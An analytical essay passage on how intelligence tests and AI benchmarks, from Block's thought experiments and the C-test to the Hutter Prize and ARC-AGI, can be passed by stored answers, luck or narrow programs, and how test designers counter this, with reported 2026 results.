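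Block discusses a similar amendment and replies that anyone who adopts it concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. He also describes a machine that simulates every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would type. This machine needs no more storage for a year of conversation than for an hour, yet Block doubts that it is intelligent. It would be as useful as the person to someone who only wants good answers to new questions.

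On a fixed test, one could require the program to be shorter than the answer key. This excludes programs that store patternless answers one by one, but not programs that exploit a pattern in the key, such as one that reproduces how the test's author shuffled the options.

### More questions and fresh questions

Adding questions to a test makes a stored answer key longer, and for some subjects a computer can easily generate more. If the instructions in Levesque's pamphlet take 5,000 bits, they are shorter than the stored sums once the test has 132 lists. But if a random number generator with a fixed seed produces the lists, a cheating program could contain the seed and just enough arithmetic for those lists, and adding questions from the same seed wouldn't make the program any longer.

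Stored answers are nearly useless if the questions are drawn after the program is fixed and there are enough possible questions. Storing the seed that generated earlier questions doesn't help either, provided nobody can predict the new seed.

A program can still pass by luck, because the search tries so many. Suppose the search draws n new yes-or-no questions for each candidate. A program that guesses passes with probability 2^-n, and about 2^g programs are shorter than the general program. If n is smaller than g, some guesser will probably pass before the search reaches the general program. The crossover is therefore around n = g, as it is for stored keys. With fresh questions, however, the search can retest each winner, and a lucky guesser will almost certainly fail the second time.

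Programs that pass these tests can still be narrow. If the question generator inserts names and numbers into 50 templates, a program with one formula per template will answer every new question correctly. It models the question generator rather than the subject, and fails when somebody writes a question in a different form.

### Hidden answers

Many competitions keep the answers secret so contestants can't copy them into their programs. Secrecy doesn't help if the selection procedure uses the hidden answers, as the search in the thought experiment does. Testers have to hold back some questions until they have chosen the program.

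Scores also reveal information about the hidden answers. If contestants can submit without limit and see how many of n yes-or-no answers are right, they can recover the whole key in n + 1 submissions by changing one answer at a time. Organizers can limit submissions and use a second hidden set for the final ranking, but a program that exploits the habits of the people who wrote both sets would still do well.

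### Interaction

In an interactive test, each step depends on what the program has just done. A table that covers every possible history soon becomes impossibly large, but only if the test's responses vary. Shah noted that in a deterministic game, a program can store a single winning sequence. New games or enough chance within a game prevent this.

An interactive program can also get its answers from someone else. Block gives the example of a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Running the program without a network connection rules this out.

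### Puzzles made by short programs

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado devised the C-test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between two series, one moving back through the alphabet a letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). Short programs generate the sequences, and a variant of the Levin cost measures their difficulty. The designers rejected sequences with rival explanations that were about equally simple. In the addition test, by contrast, the eight-bit counter and the addition rule both fit, and either could be the shorter program.

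A program can still do well by exploiting how the sequences are made. If each comes from a program of up to 20 bits in some small language, there are only about two million such programs, and a cheating program could try them one by one until one fits. The IQ-test program did well with only a few rules for sequences.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive successor in 2010. Short programs generate the agent's environments, which get more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. Trying every possible rule still works in simple environments, but each extra bit of complexity doubles the time it takes, so a time limit rules out this method as the environments get harder.

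### Counting the size of the program

The Hutter Prize is for compressing enwik9, a public file containing one gigabyte of text from Wikipedia. Storing the text in the program gives an entrant no advantage, because the program's size counts toward the score. According to the rules quoted on Slashdot, an entrant's compressor must turn enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, and the score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. The archive includes the decompressor, so moving a megabyte of text from the compressed data into the decompressor leaves the total unchanged.

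The prize's website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the record as about 110 MB, or 0.88 bits per byte of text. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, the latest winners it lists, set it with the program fx2-cmix.

Counting the program's size doesn't prevent it from exploiting quirks of this file. A trick that takes one kilobyte of code and saves two improves the score even if it is useless on any other text. Fraser (2026) suspects in *The Hutter Prize* that recent entries are heavily overfitted in this way. Gwern suggests testing entries on text written later.

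A gigabyte of text is also too little to justify including a large language model. The files for Kimi K3 are 1,560 times as large as enwik9. If such a model saved 0.05 bytes more per byte of text than the current record, it would have to compress about 31 terabytes of text to make up for the size of its weights. *cmix-obias*, a later submission, includes a small pre-trained network with 23,002 bytes of weights.

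### ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks combine hidden questions, puzzles with few examples and, in the latest version, interaction. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

Each puzzle is therefore a very small fixed test followed by a new question. With ten colors, a ten-by-ten grid takes about 332 bits to store, so three example answers take about 1,000 bits. Many of the rules can be written in fewer bits in a suitable language. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger searched for the programs that best compress each puzzle's examples, without a neural network. They scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with 30 seconds of processor time per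 puzzle.

The benchmarks have public puzzles for development, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a private set that contest entries have to solve offline. Only secrecy protects the private set from memorization, because its answer key is short. If each of the 120 private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 needs one ten-by-ten grid as its answer, the key takes about 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes.

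Contestants found narrow ways to solve the first version, from 2019. In the 2020 contest, the winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Together, the entries solved 49% of them, and the organizers later took this as a sign that many of the puzzles could be solved by brute force. They also worried that contestants had by then received up to 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles.

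Another approach was to learn the concepts that the puzzle authors use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles, without the answers it would be tested on. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers removed puzzles that had been easy to solve by brute force and added more that combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. An agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with humans, which penalizes blind trial and error. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that there are 135 games and that two leading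 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1% on the semi-private ones that spring.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. When it could also run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened in the game, so each move was a new test that wrong rules could fail.

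Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the contest results of December 4 and other recent scores:

| Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | Winning entry of 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | Tufa Labs' winning entry | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
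| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |

Contestants submitted 98,208 entries in the two contests. Picking the best of these finished programs can select for at most about 17 bits of luck, far less than one grid takes to store. Teams could gain more by adjusting their entries based on public leaderboard scores, but the final ranking used other puzzles. Luck and stored answers therefore can't explain a score of 91.25%.

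The software around a model can greatly raise its score. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for a system built around Claude Opus 5, compared with a 30% baseline for the model. Such software could encode the games' format, but preserving a model's earlier reasoning doesn't supply any answers.

A perfect score on the public games is weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent, Tycho, that scored 100% on them in July 2026. Tycho builds and tests a model of each game's rules, but a program that stored a winning sequence for each public game could get the same score.

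The hidden games still cover a narrow range. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, and doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Specialized programs can also do surprisingly well on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the previous year's winning score on the private set.
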